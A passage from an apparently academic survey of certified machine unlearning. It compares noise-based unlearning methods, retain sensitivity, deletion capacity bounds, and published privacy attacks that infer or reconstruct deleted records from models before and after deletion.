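The calculation doesn't depend on both models training on the same retain set. Two unrelated datasets would also produce clipped gradients at most 2C₁ apart, so the noisy phase hides the retained data as thoroughly as the forget set. It even hides whether the model was trained on any data at all. Certified unlearning doesn't require this, as Heinzler and colleagues point out, and the next section examines how much the noise can be reduced as a result.

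### Unlearning that amounts to retraining

A certificate obtained this way gives the deleted person strong protection. If the noisy phase removes almost all of the original model, it also removes almost all of the influence of that person's record, and the training that follows doesn't use the record. But the developer may not save much computation compared with retraining, and unlearning is supposed to provide that saving.

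Dolgova and Stich turn this doubt into an argument. The certificate holds for any two starting models, so one of them could be an untrained network with random weights. Let U be the whole unlearning procedure, and call a model a failure if its accuracy is below some target. Then

Pr[U(untrained) fails] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(trained) fails] + 2δ.

Suppose ε = 1 and the procedure misses the target 5% of the time when it starts from the trained model. Starting from random weights, it would miss the target at most about 14% of the time. If it also took far fewer steps than retraining, it would be a much faster way to train from scratch. So a method with this kind of certificate cannot guarantee good accuracy while using much less computation than the best available retraining.

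The argument assumes that a 14% failure rate takes about as many training steps to reach as a 5% rate. Dolgova and Stich accept that this may not always be true and describe the result as a tension, not an impossibility. The minimum noise is also specific to this proof, and another analysis might need less. A large ε weakens the argument too. At ε = 50, unless failures are extremely rare, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality rules nothing out.

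If brief further training restores a model's accuracy, its weights probably still held much of what it had learned. Some of that information may concern the forget set, and only a small ε would rule this out. Recovery that takes as long as training from scratch is more consistent with a strong certificate, but then the developer has saved no time by unlearning.

### Adding noise to one block of weights at a time

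To preserve more accuracy, Dolgova and Stich divide the weights into k blocks, which can be layers or random combinations of weights, and run the noisy steps on one block at a time while the others stay fixed. Each block gets 1/k of the permitted Rényi divergence, and its clipping limits shrink by a factor of √k. These two changes cancel, so the noise in each weight stays the same. Every block eventually receives noise, but no single step disturbs the whole network. The steps on later blocks can presumably compensate for some of the noise in earlier ones.

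The second change replaces 2C₀, the starting gap that covers any two models, with an estimate of the distance between the original and the retrained model. The estimate is a cautious value taken from the distances between ten pairs of models. Both models in a pair use the same seeds and data order, but one trains on the original data and the other on a copy with the forget set replaced by retained records. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the estimate was 0.25 with 10% of the training images deleted at random. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, it was 50.

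The table shows test accuracy after a whole class is deleted. The test set apparently still includes that class, so the maximum accuracy is about 90%. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over ten cases, each with a different class deleted.

| Dataset | ε | Noisy fine-tuning | Block-wise version | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 75 | 14.2% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| MNIST | 90 | 34.8% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
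| CIFAR-10 | 165,000 | not reported | 83.8% | 85.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the block-wise version took 0.8 minutes, compared with 44 for retraining. With ViT-Tiny and random deletions, ordinary noisy fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of further training did not restore it. With the four-block version, accuracy fell to 21% at ε = 30 and recovered to 89%. At ε = 50, it fell to 42% and recovered to 90%. The number of blocks made little difference to the final accuracy. The procedure took roughly 91 seconds, with about two spent on the noisy steps and the rest on ordinary fine-tuning.

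These are large improvements in accuracy, but the values of ε are far too high to guarantee much privacy. A single large ε can overstate the risk, as the census example showed, so it helps to check the underlying Rényi bound. At ε = 30 and δ = 0.00001, that bound permits a gap about 4.3 times the size of the noise. With Gaussian noise, an attacker could then achieve a true-positive rate 97 percentage points above the false-positive rate. At ε = 165,000, the certificate rules out almost nothing.

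Dolgova and Stich did not use a smaller ε because their formula would then require much more noise. With their settings for ViT-Tiny, each noisy step adds noise of about 0.05 to a weight at ε = 50, but would have to add about 1.7 at ε = 1.

The certificate also depends on the estimated distance. Even if ten pairs of models all stay within a limit, the chance that another pair exceeds it could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). That chance in effect adds to δ, which is 0.00001 in the certificate. Dolgova and Stich describe their guarantee as conditional on the estimate. A developer who later finds the estimate too low can recalculate ε without repeating the unlearning, but doubling the distance quadruples the Rényi part of ε. They also mention that the distance can be bounded theoretically for some kinds of loss and for certain shallow networks, so the certificate would no longer depend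 on a handful of training runs.

The ten pairs also require 20 training runs before the first deletion. A developer can reuse the estimate for similar requests, so these runs are worthwhile only if many such requests arrive.

### Starting again from a private model

Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, apply differential privacy to an early version of a language model and add no noise during unlearning. Their method has three stages:

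1. The developer trains a base model on all the data with differential privacy and stores it.
2. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the base on the same data in the ordinary way, to recover the lost accuracy, and publishes the result.
3. When a deletion request arrives, the developer discards the published model, returns to the base and fine-tunes it on the retain set only.

The base model would be much the same if the deleted record had never been in the data, and the new round of fine-tuning doesn't use that record. The unlearned model therefore has the same ε and δ guarantee as the base, by the post-processing property of differential privacy. Further deletion requests start from the same base, so they don't weaken the guarantee for a record already deleted.

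Al Mahmud and colleagues tried two ways of making the base private, DP-SGD and DP-MLM. DP-MLM randomly replaces noun phrases in the training text with others of similar meaning, and a developer can leave public documents such as Wikipedia unchanged. They tested both methods on Microsoft's language model Phi-1.5B, but only DP-MLM on Meta's larger Llama2-7B, because DP-SGD took too much computation.

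The training data came from TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer appears, in the right order, in the model's answer.

| Model | Score before TOFU | Private base | Published model | Epochs to retrain | Epochs to unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 10 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 6 | 3 |

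The unlearned models performed about as well as retrained ones after half as many epochs, or passes over the data. Yet the privately trained base models answered the questions hardly better than models that had never seen TOFU, and Phi's did slightly worse. Al Mahmud and colleagues expect private training to give a model a general understanding of the data, which then helps it learn the details faster. That could explain why fewer epochs were enough, but the base models' scores give no evidence of such understanding. For Phi with DP-SGD, raising ε from 0.5 to 100 barely changed the results. The researchers attribute this to the clipping and the controlled noise, but another possible explanation is that the base model learned very little from TOFU at any setting.

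Al Mahmud and colleagues recommend ε = 1 as a good compromise. In DP-SGD, this ε applies to one record, here a single question and answer, and each invented author has 20 records. By group privacy, ε is 20 for one author and 200 for a 5% forget set, which contains 200 records. With DP-MLM, ε also adds up over the phrases replaced within a record. A developer who wants ε = 1 for a whole person would have to train the base model with a per-record ε of about 0.05, well below the smallest value in the experiments.

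### Whom the noise protects

These methods use the same tools as differentially private training, but in different ways. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to hide any one record, whereas Koloskova and colleagues clip the gradient as a whole to limit how far two models can drift apart. The methods also differ in when the developer adds noise and whether training without noise follows.

| Method | Original training | Unlearning | Guarantee for retained records at the end |
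|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin unlearning | Noisy throughout | Noisy steps | About ε₀ |
| Noisy fine-tuning, ordinary or block-wise | No noise | Noisy steps, then ordinary training | None |
| DP2Unlearning | Private base, then ordinary training | Ordinary training from the base | None |

Only Langevin unlearning resembles differential privacy for everyone in the data. People whose records are retained keep roughly the protection of the original training, while those whose records are deleted get a smaller ε. The other methods end with ordinary training on the retained records, after which the model may memorise them as any other model would.

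Koloskova and colleagues' noisy phase protects the retained records, as calculated above, so a developer could in principle stop there and publish a model that is private for everyone. At ε = 1, that model would be close to random noise. The later training that makes it useful again also removes the protection for people whose records are retained.

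## How much less noise unlearning needs than differential privacy

Unlike differential privacy, certified unlearning compares only models made from the same retain set. Heinzler and colleagues used this difference to develop a rule for choosing the noise. The rule reduces the noise a thousandfold for some computations but barely changes it for others.

### Sensitivity for a fixed retain set

Let f be a computation whose result the developer wants to publish, and let m be the largest number of records that people may ask to delete. There are three ways to measure how far those records can move the result:

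- **Global sensitivity** is the largest value of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all datasets D and D′ that differ in at most m records.
- **Local sensitivity** at D is the same maximum with D fixed, so that only D′ varies.
- **Retain sensitivity** at R is the largest value of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m records.

Retain sensitivity covers only additions to the retain set, because the original dataset was the retain set plus the deleted data. It never exceeds local sensitivity, which never exceeds global sensitivity.

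The median shows how far apart retain sensitivity and global sensitivity can be. Suppose the retained data are 1,001 numbers spaced 0.001 apart from 0 to 1, so their median is 0.500. If the dataset had also contained a 1 before the deletion, its median would have been 0.5005. No other single number could have moved the median further, so the retain sensitivity for one deletion is 0.0005. The global sensitivity is 0.5, because 501 zeros and 500 ones have a median of 0, and adding another 1 raises it to 0.5. For two deletions, the retain sensitivity is 0.001 and the global sensitivity is 1.

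At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian formula with the global sensitivity for one deletion gives noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is too large for a number between 0 and 1 to be useful after the noise is added. With the retain sensitivity, the standard deviation is 0.0024.

The median gains this much because its worst case is very different from ordinary data. A mean gains little. If the retained numbers average 0.4, adding one number can move a mean of 1,000 numbers by up to 0.0006, compared with a global sensitivity of 0.001.

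Heinzler and colleagues also computed the weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. In a network of migration flows, half the links had a weight of 2 or less, but the heaviest had a weight of 28,010. Global sensitivity has to allow for the heaviest link, and retain sensitivity was typically orders of magnitude smaller. In a network of Bitcoin traders, all weights were between 1 and 21, and the two sensitivities were nearly equal.

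### Why the noise may depend on the retained data

The proof that this smaller noise is enough for unlearning is short. Suppose the developer computes a result from R ∪ U, where U is the forget set, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ(R) = (retain sensitivity at R) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The reference is the result from R alone, plus noise chosen by the same rule. The developer knows R in both cases, so both results get the same amount of noise. Before the noise is added, the two results differ by at most the retain sensitivity, because U is one of the sets Z in its definition. The outputs therefore follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are close enough together for the usual Gaussian mechanism proof to apply. This makes the outputs (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

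The same argument covers methods that correct the model before adding noise. For these methods, retain sensitivity measures the largest error that the correction could leave for any permitted forget set. At least one permitted set leaves an error that large, so the developer can't add much less Gaussian noise than retain sensitivity calls for if the certificate is to hold for every such set.

The argument fails for differential privacy because the two results may not get the same noise. Suppose a developer sets the noise by local sensitivity and publishes the median of 501 zeros and 499 ones. The median is 0, and adding or removing any one record doesn't change it. The local sensitivity is therefore zero, so the developer publishes the median without noise.

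Adding another 1 to the data leaves the median at 0, but the local sensitivity is now 0.5, because one more 1 would raise the median to 0.5. The developer therefore adds noise of 2.4, and the published number is almost certainly not 0. An observer who knows the other 1,000 records can tell from the noise alone whether the additional person is in the data.

Unlearning needs no noise for this pair of datasets. If the additional person asks for deletion, the retain set is the 501 zeros and 499 ones, whose retain sensitivity is zero. The median is 0 with or without the additional person.

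However, the developer has to base the noise on the retain set, not the original data. Noise based on the original data would again be 2.4, while a model retrained without the deleted person would get none. Heinzler and colleagues reject a related measure, down sensitivity, because it depends on the forget set, which retraining doesn't use.

### Gains for trained models

For a model trained by minimising an average loss, the standard limit on how far m records can shift the weights is mL/(nλ). Here n is the number of retained records, L is the limit on the size of the gradient of each record's loss, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The limit contains λ because a worst-case dataset might add no curvature in some direction, so that only the penalty limits the shift.

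Most real datasets add curvature. Heinzler and colleagues replace λ with λ_R, the smallest curvature of the retained loss in any direction, at any weights the model is allowed to take. The limit becomes mL/(nλ_R), so the noise falls to λ/λ_R times its previous level. This holds however unusual the deleted records were, as long as their gradients stay within L.

The Newton step's error grows with 1/λ³, so the factor is (λ/λ_R)³. *Descent-to-Delete* also benefits, because its gradient steps start closer to the retrained weights and approach them faster.

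The experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Heinzler and colleagues first used random projection to reduce each image to between 15 and 50 features. The table shows the gains calculated from their measurements of the data, for logistic regression with λ = 0.0001 and weights of length at most 1.

| Features | Smallest eigenvalue of the data | Noise reduction without a correction | Noise reduction after a Newton step |
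|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0251 | 50-fold | 130,000-fold |
| 20 | 0.0173 | 35-fold | 43,000-fold |
| 25 | 0.0126 | 26-fold | 17,000-fold |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold |

These factors compare two upper bounds on sensitivity, so they may not match the ratio of the true sensitivities. They also depend heavily on the projection. Before projection, some pixels are black in every image, so the data add no curvature for those weights and λ_R is hardly larger than λ.

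At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000000001, noise set by retain sensitivity often brought test accuracy close to that of retraining, even when λ was small. With noise set by the global limit, accuracy was acceptable when λ was large but close to random guessing when λ was small. But with 50 features, squared error and a small λ, even the smaller noise set by retain sensitivity did not restore accuracy within 1,000 gradient steps.

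The developer needs more storage and computation to reduce the noise. Sekhari and colleagues' method works without the training data, but calculating σ(R) assumes access to the whole retain set. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to find λ_R and similar quantities efficiently. For a deep network, λ_R may be zero or negative, in which case this limit doesn't exist.

### How many records can be deleted

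If each deletion needs less noise, the developer can delete more records before accuracy suffers. But deletions can reduce accuracy even without noise. Suppose 1,000 people each record a fair coin flip as 0 or 1, with 500 of each, and 100 people who recorded a 1 ask for deletion. Exact unlearning gives a mean of 400/900, or 0.444. This is the correct mean of the retained numbers but a worse estimate of the true value, 0.5. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data while staying accurate, even with full access to the retain set.

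For strongly convex losses, *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* finds that retraining has an expected error on new data of the order of

1/n + (m/n)²,

above the best possible, where n is now the size of the original dataset. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from losing m records that somebody may have chosen to do the most damage. If the permitted error is α, retraining can therefore handle about n√α deletions.

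Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that approximate unlearning can match this number. In their method, the developer first chooses noise small enough to keep the error within α, then runs gradient descent on the retain set until the residual error is small enough for that noise to hide. A model with more parameters must have less noise in each weight, and so a smaller residual error, but the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

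The table compares the methods for a million records, α = 0.01 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier figures of 10,000 deletions for differential privacy and 100,000 for the Newton step treated the permitted error as a constant, but the formulas here include it. The Newton figures use the sharper analysis in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility*.

| Method | Deletion capacity | With 10,000 parameters | With 1,000,000 parameters |
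|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, no update | n√(α/d) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Newton step plus noise | n(α/d)^(1/4) | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| Gradient descent plus noise | n√α | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Retraining | n√α | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Sekhari and colleagues had asked whether the number of parameters must limit deletion capacity, and the result in the third row shows that it need not. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility* identified a mistake in the original proof, but correcting it changes only the constants. The last two rows are equal, so the advantage of gradient descent over retraining is that it needs less computation, and the saving is only logarithmic.

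The capacity in the first row can't be improved. Huang and Canonne prove that, for strongly convex losses, methods based on differential privacy have a capacity on the order of nε√α/√(d ln(1/δ)). For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, α replaces √α, so at α = 0.01 these methods can handle a tenth as many deletions.

Huang and Canonne state this limit for every method that stores nothing about the data except the model. That seems too broad, since the mean in the earlier example also minimises a strongly convex loss, and storing only the number of records alongside it allows exact deletion. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility* states the limit more narrowly, for methods that use neither stored information nor the deleted records. This fits the earlier point that unlearning without such information amounts to differential privacy for groups. Huang and Canonne also point out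 that storing more about the data is risky because somebody may steal it.

Could unlearning be more accurate than retraining? *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility* proves that the best achievable error, apart from a factor that depends on the shape of the loss, is

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

With 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.998, so retraining is practically optimal. The factor becomes small only when ε is much larger than the number of parameters, and such a large ε offers hardly any protection. The method that achieves the small factor then usually returns a model close to the original, so it gains accuracy by keeping the benefit of the deleted data.

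Allowing a positive δ does not improve this rate, although it often helps under differential privacy. With δ = 0, a private model's error from covering m deletions is about (d/ε)² times retraining's error of (m/n)². For d = 100 parameters and ε = 1, the factor is 10,000.

### Records unlike the rest

All these capacities assume that the forget set and the retain set come from the same population, even if someone chooses the worst possible records to forget. Allouah and colleagues call this in-distribution forgetting. In their out-of-distribution case, the forget set can contain anything, such as corrupted entries or data from a very different group of people.

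One such record can make unlearning slower than retraining. Suppose 999 numbers average 0.4 and the last one is 1,000,000, so the mean is about 1,000. Unlearning the last number with gradient descent starts about 1,000 away from the correct mean of 0.4, while retraining from zero starts only 0.4 away. If each step shrinks the distance by 10%, unlearning takes about 74 more steps. Allouah and colleagues prove that for some losses a single record can make the starting distance arbitrarily large.

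Retain sensitivity doesn't help when an added number can have any size, because the retain sensitivity of the mean is then infinite. The methods in earlier sections avoid this problem by assuming a limit on each record's gradient, but ordinary least-squares regression has no such limit unless the data and the weights are bounded.

Allouah and colleagues instead change the original training. At each step, for each weight, the developer discards the f largest and f smallest gradient values and averages the rest, where f is the number of records that may later need deleting. Outliers then have little influence, so the trained model is close to the one that training on the retained data alone would have produced. The time to unlearn depends only on how many records are forgotten and how well the model can fit the retained ones, and no longer on how extreme the forgotten records are.

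They tested this on a linear regression with 1,000 artificial records, of which one, 100 or 450 had shifted labels and later had to be forgotten. Unlearning could take ten times as many steps after ordinary training as after trimmed training. The method also gives a guarantee against attackers who contribute records designed to make deletion slow, as in the experiments of Marchant and colleagues. But the developer has to choose f before training, and the proof covers at most a third of the data. Trimming presumably also makes the model less accurate for people with unusual records who never ask for deletion, since it can't distinguish their records from corrupted ones.

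### Setting the noise for one request

Even within one population, some records are harder to unlearn than others. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) predicts this difficulty from each record's privacy loss, a limit on how much that record changes the trained model's distribution. The bound for Langevin unlearning suggests why this should work. In the earlier example, reducing ε from 8 to 0.5 took 28 noisy steps, but reducing it from 1 to 0.5 took seven. If the worst record in a dataset starts at 8 and a typical one at 1, treating every request as the worst case uses 21 unnecessary steps on the typical record.

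*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* applies the same idea to certificates. The noise depends on the particular retain and forget sets, so a request that is not the worst case needs less noise for the same ε and δ. Suppose we delete one of 1,000 numbers and the other 999 average 0.4. Deleting a 0.9 shifts the mean by 0.0005 and deleting a 0.5 shifts it by 0.0001, while the retain sensitivity is 0.0006 in both cases.

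The certificate is weaker, however. As Heinzler and colleagues point out, the reference procedure may also depend on the forget set, so the unlearned model is compared with one whose noise was chosen for this particular deletion. An observer who can estimate the amount of noise, perhaps from a model with many weights that all carry the same amount, may then learn whether the person whose record was deleted was typical or an outlier.

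The earlier argument that certified unlearning hides whether the deleted record was x or y also relied on a shared reference, so it fails if x and y have different references.

| Approach | What determines the noise | What the certificate compares | Which requests it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The worst possible dataset | Any two datasets that differ in one record | All, within the group size chosen in advance |
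| Retain sensitivity | The retain set | Unlearning and retraining on the same retain set | Any forget set of up to m records |
| Gradient descent plus noise (Allouah and colleagues) | The permitted error | Unlearning and retraining on the same retain set | Any forget set of up to f records, given enough steps |
| Per-instance unlearning | The retain set and the forget set | Unlearning and a reference chosen for the request | One particular request |

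### What the smaller noise no longer hides

Retain sensitivity needs less noise because the developer no longer hides the retained records. For example, when the developer publishes the median of zeros and ones and the retain set has 501 zeros and 499 ones, the developer answers a deletion request by publishing exactly 0. If the retain set has one more person, whose number is 1, the developer adds noise of 2.4. The certificate for the deleted record is valid in both cases. But an observer who knows the other 1,000 retained records can tell almost with certainty whether that person is in the retain set, just as when the developer set the noise by local sensitivity.

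The certificate doesn't cover that person, and a later section describes the attacks that exploit this.

A developer who wants to protect everyone can keep the larger noise of differential privacy, and retain sensitivity then gives the deleted people a better guarantee without adding more noise. Suppose a model has ε = 1 for one record, and for ten records the retain sensitivity is a tenth of the global sensitivity. Group privacy alone gives ε = 10 for ten deletions, but the analysis by Heinzler and colleagues reduces it to 1. The developer doesn't have to publish a second model, so nobody can compare the versions before and after the deletion. Private training still lowers the model's accuracy.

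## What the deleted person is still exposed to

In the earlier example of exact unlearning, a person whose number is 0.9 leaves a dataset of 1,000 numbers, and the mean changes from 0.4 to 0.3994995. The certificate holds with ε = 0. Before the deletion, the person's number was hidden in an average with 999 others. But if the developer publishes both means, anyone can recover it by multiplying each mean by its count and subtracting: 400 − 399.1 = 0.9. This is the differencing attack on Rick's salary, except that someone leaves the data instead of joining it.

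### Why the certificate doesn't cover two models

Differential privacy would have prevented this. If the developer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0048 to each mean, each release has ε = 1. The attacker's subtraction multiplies that noise by about 1,000, so the result is typically off by 6.8, which makes it useless for guessing a number between 0 and 1. Composition extends the protection to every other way of combining the two releases. People who stay in the data contribute to both means, so their total is ε = 2, while the person who left contributes only to the first, so their total remains 1.

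Certified unlearning has no composition rule, so nothing limits what an exact first release and the second one reveal together.

Noise in the second release doesn't necessarily protect the deleted person, because the developer chooses it to hide the residual error, which can be far smaller than the record's effect. In the earlier logistic regression with a million records, one record can shift the weights by up to 0.0002. After a Newton step, the certificate requires noise of only 0.0000048 per weight. An attacker who suspects that a particular record was deleted can calculate which way its removal would push the weights and measure the change in that direction. For the most influential records, the change is about 40 times the noise. Without the correction, the certificate would have required noise of 0.00097, about five times the largest shift. A better correction therefore allows less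 noise but makes the deleted record easier to detect by comparing the two models.

### Finding out which record was deleted

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that tests whether a particular record was deleted. Gao, Garg and colleagues summarise it in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022). The attacker has a candidate record and access to the models before and after the deletion. The attacker decides whether the candidate is the deleted record by using a classifier trained on the probabilities that such pairs of models assign to deleted and other records. The attack worked much better than ordinary membership inference on the original model.

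Gao and colleagues use a simpler attack that needs no classifier. In their game, the attacker gets two training records and can query the original model. The developer deletes one of the two at random and retrains from scratch. The attacker then queries the new model and guesses that the deleted record is the one whose loss rose more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

This should work if training finds the lowest possible total loss. The retrained model has the lowest total loss on the retained records, so that total cannot rise when it replaces the old model. The old model had the lowest total on all the records, including the deleted one, so the deleted record's loss must rise by at least as much as the retained total falls. If the total for 999 retained records falls by 0.5, their average loss falls by about 0.0005, while the deleted record's loss rises by at least 0.5. A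 single retained record's loss can still rise by more than the deleted record's, so the attack sometimes fails.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 1,000 games for each model and dataset. The first two tasks predict a number and the last two predict a class.

| Model | House prices | Diabetes progression | Breast tumours | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 99.8% | 99.8% | 69.1% | 72.9% |
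| Support vector machine | 93.9% | 99.2% | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 80.4% | 72.2% | 83.5% | 62.5% |

An attacker who doesn't know the records' correct labels can guess that the deleted record is the one whose prediction changed more. For linear regression on house prices, this still succeeded 99.1% of the time. These datasets were small, from 442 to 5,000 records, and a single record affects the model less when the dataset is larger. But the attack also identified most deletions from image classifiers trained on 15,000 or more photographs, even when the developer removed 100 photographs at once.

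The game is easier for the attacker than some real situations, because the attacker knows that one of the two records was deleted. Gao and colleagues compare this with a redacted document, which shows that something is missing but should not show what.

### Recovering the record itself

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the deleted record, whereas the attacker in the game above already has it and learns only that somebody deleted it. Gao and colleagues demonstrate one on the nearest-neighbour classifier, the earlier example of perfect deletion without privacy. They trained it to name the language of a handwritten character, deleted one character, and queried the classifier before and after the deletion with a separate set of characters. If the answer for a character changed, its nearest stored neighbour must have been the deleted image. The attacker reconstructs that image by setting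 each pixel to black or white by majority vote among the characters whose answers changed.

This attack reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted images. When Gao and colleagues fed those 40 back into the classifier, it assigned 35 to the right language. Without the second model, the same method achieved this for only one image. The attack presumably fails when the next-nearest stored image is from the same language, because then few answers change.

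A similar attack works on simple language models that predict each word from the one before. Any pair of words that becomes less likely after the deletion must have appeared in the deleted sentence, and the attacker can link the pairs into a chain.

Linear regression is a more surprising target because a single linear model usually reveals little. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran a state-of-the-art membership inference attack on linear models of income data, and it did hardly better than guessing. But they could reconstruct a deleted person's record almost perfectly from the weights before and after the deletion.

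The algebra behind this is short. Write w\* for the original weights and w⁻ for the retrained ones. The deleted record has features x and outcome y. Let C be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the original records, plus the penalty on large weights. At the minimum of the squared error,

C w\* = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Deleting the record removes its share from both sides:

(C − xxᵀ) w⁻ = Σ yᵢxᵢ − yx.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

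C(w\* − w⁻) = (y − xᵀw⁻) x.

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. So the change in the weights, multiplied by C, is a multiple of the deleted person's feature vector. Most regressions also include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, which determines the feature vector's length.

Suppose three people have 0, 1 and 2 years of experience and earn bonuses of 0, 1 and 2. A fourth has 3 years and a bonus of 5. The best line through all four has a slope of 1.6 and an intercept of −0.4. After the fourth person is deleted, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. Subtracting the new weights from the old gives (0.6, −0.4). For these four people, C has the rows (14, 6) and (6, 4), and multiplying C by that difference gives (6, 2). Dividing by the second entry gives (3, 1), so the deleted person had 3 years of experience. The second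 entry, 2, is how far that person's bonus was above the new line's prediction of 3, so the bonus was 5.

A real attacker doesn't know C, because it depends on the private data. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records of similar people. To recover the features, the attacker needs only the proportions of C, since the division cancels its overall size. To recover the outcome, the attacker also needs to know roughly how many records the developer used.

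The general version of the attack is Guo and colleagues' Newton step, w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ, in reverse. The attacker sees both sets of weights, estimates the Hessian H from public data and recovers the deleted record's gradient Δ:

H(w⁻ − w\*) ≈ Δ.

For a linear model, the gradient of the loss on the deleted record is a multiple of the record's features. If the linear model sits on top of a fixed network, the attacker first recovers the network's internal representation of the record, then searches for an input that produces that representation.

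Bertran and colleagues tested this attack on census data from three US states and on three sets of small images, always retraining the model fully after the deletion. On income regressions, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, although the models explained only about 30% of the variation in income. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the reconstructions were recognisable. The attack mostly did much better than choosing the public record whose prediction had changed most, but it did only about as well for support vector machines with randomly transformed features.

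The attack needs the exact weights and works best when the developer deletes one record at a time. If several people's records are deleted together, the right-hand side of the equation becomes a sum of their features, each multiplied by the model's error on that person. Processing requests in batches would therefore make reconstruction harder, but it gives no guarantee, because an attacker who knows everyone else in the batch can subtract their contributions and recover the remaining record.

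### Whether the earlier model should count

All of these attacks need the model from before the deletion. Chourasia and Shah leave such attacks out of their analysis, arguing that a right to erasure doesn't cover what somebody published before the request. This is their own reading of the law, but it makes some practical sense because a developer can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

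Another reply is that people may accept the risk. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, argue that a person should be free to make an informed decision to delete, even if a differencing attack might then expose their data. This seems reasonable for somebody who objects to a company using their data at all, but less convincing for somebody who wants privacy. The income models were close to harmless until the person's deletion request made their record recoverable. Few people would expect that, so the developer would have to tell them for their decision to be informed.

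Neither reply settles whether a person is safe from an attacker who sees only models released after the deletion. Chourasia and Shah give two arguments that an unlearning certificate doesn't guarantee even this protection.

### When other people's requests carry the trace

The first reason is that people may decide whether to leave after seeing what a model reveals. Chourasia and Shah illustrate such adaptive requests with records that can be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The developer publishes the sum of the records and handles deletions exactly, by recomputing the sum. An observer knows that the data were either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2} and wants to know whether the middle record was −1 or 1. The observer also knows that everyone with a negative number will leave if the published sum is negative, and that everyone with a positive number will leave otherwise.

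| Original data | First sum | Who leaves | Sum after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

The observer never sees the first sum or the requests, but can still work out the deleted record from the final sum. If the sum is 2, the record was −1, and if it is −2, the record was 1. Retraining doesn't prevent this, because the retained records now depend on the deleted one.

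The numbers are contrived, but the mechanism may be realistic. Chourasia and Shah imagine that a published model reveals that one person was in its training data, and that many members of the same group then ask for deletion. Anyone who later notices that the model has become worse for this group can infer which group the person belonged to.

They also prove a stronger version for a developer who publishes an exact median. An attacker sees the first median, then arranges for randomly chosen records to be replaced, one by one, with copies of that value. When the owner of the original median record leaves at the tenth change, the new median still equals the deleted value with probability at least 99.2%. The attacker must control many other records, so the result shows how completely the guarantee can fail more than it shows how an attack would usually happen.

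### Hiding the method's random choices

Gupta, Jung and colleagues had already studied adaptive requests in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), but their concern was whether such requests can make an unlearned model differ from a retrained one. They focus mainly on the sharding method described at the start, with the data split at random. This method gives exact unlearning when the requests are fixed in advance.

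Suppose a dataset contains two copies of every record and is split at random into three shards. Each sub-model can label only the records in its own shard, and the published answer is the majority vote. The vote is right only if a record's two copies landed in different shards, which happens two-thirds of the time. Now suppose everyone whose record is classified correctly asks for deletion. Both copies of each remaining record are in the same shard, so the model misclassifies every remaining record. Retraining would shuffle the remaining data again and get about two-thirds right. The two models are easy to tell apart, although the developer carried out every deletion exactly.

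Gupta and colleagues tested a more realistic attack on image classifiers made of two or six networks, each trained on one shard and published. Networks tend to be most confident about images they have trained on, so the attacker guesses that each image belongs to the shard of the network most confident about it. The attacker then targets half of the shards, requests deletion of all images that seem to belong to them, and checks whether the targeted networks have become less accurate than the others. After full retraining, the targeted half would do worse 50% of the time. The table gives the six-shard results with and without noise in training, as 95% confidence intervals from 300 runs.

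| Dataset | Targeted half worse, no noise | Targeted half worse, with noise | Accuracy after deletion, no noise | Accuracy after deletion, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89–95% | 49–60% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 82–90% | 48–59% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 85–92% | 49–61% | 97.3% | 91.3% |

The attack worked even though it picked the right shard for only 30% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 17% by chance. With enough noise, the attack had no detectable effect, though another attack might still succeed.

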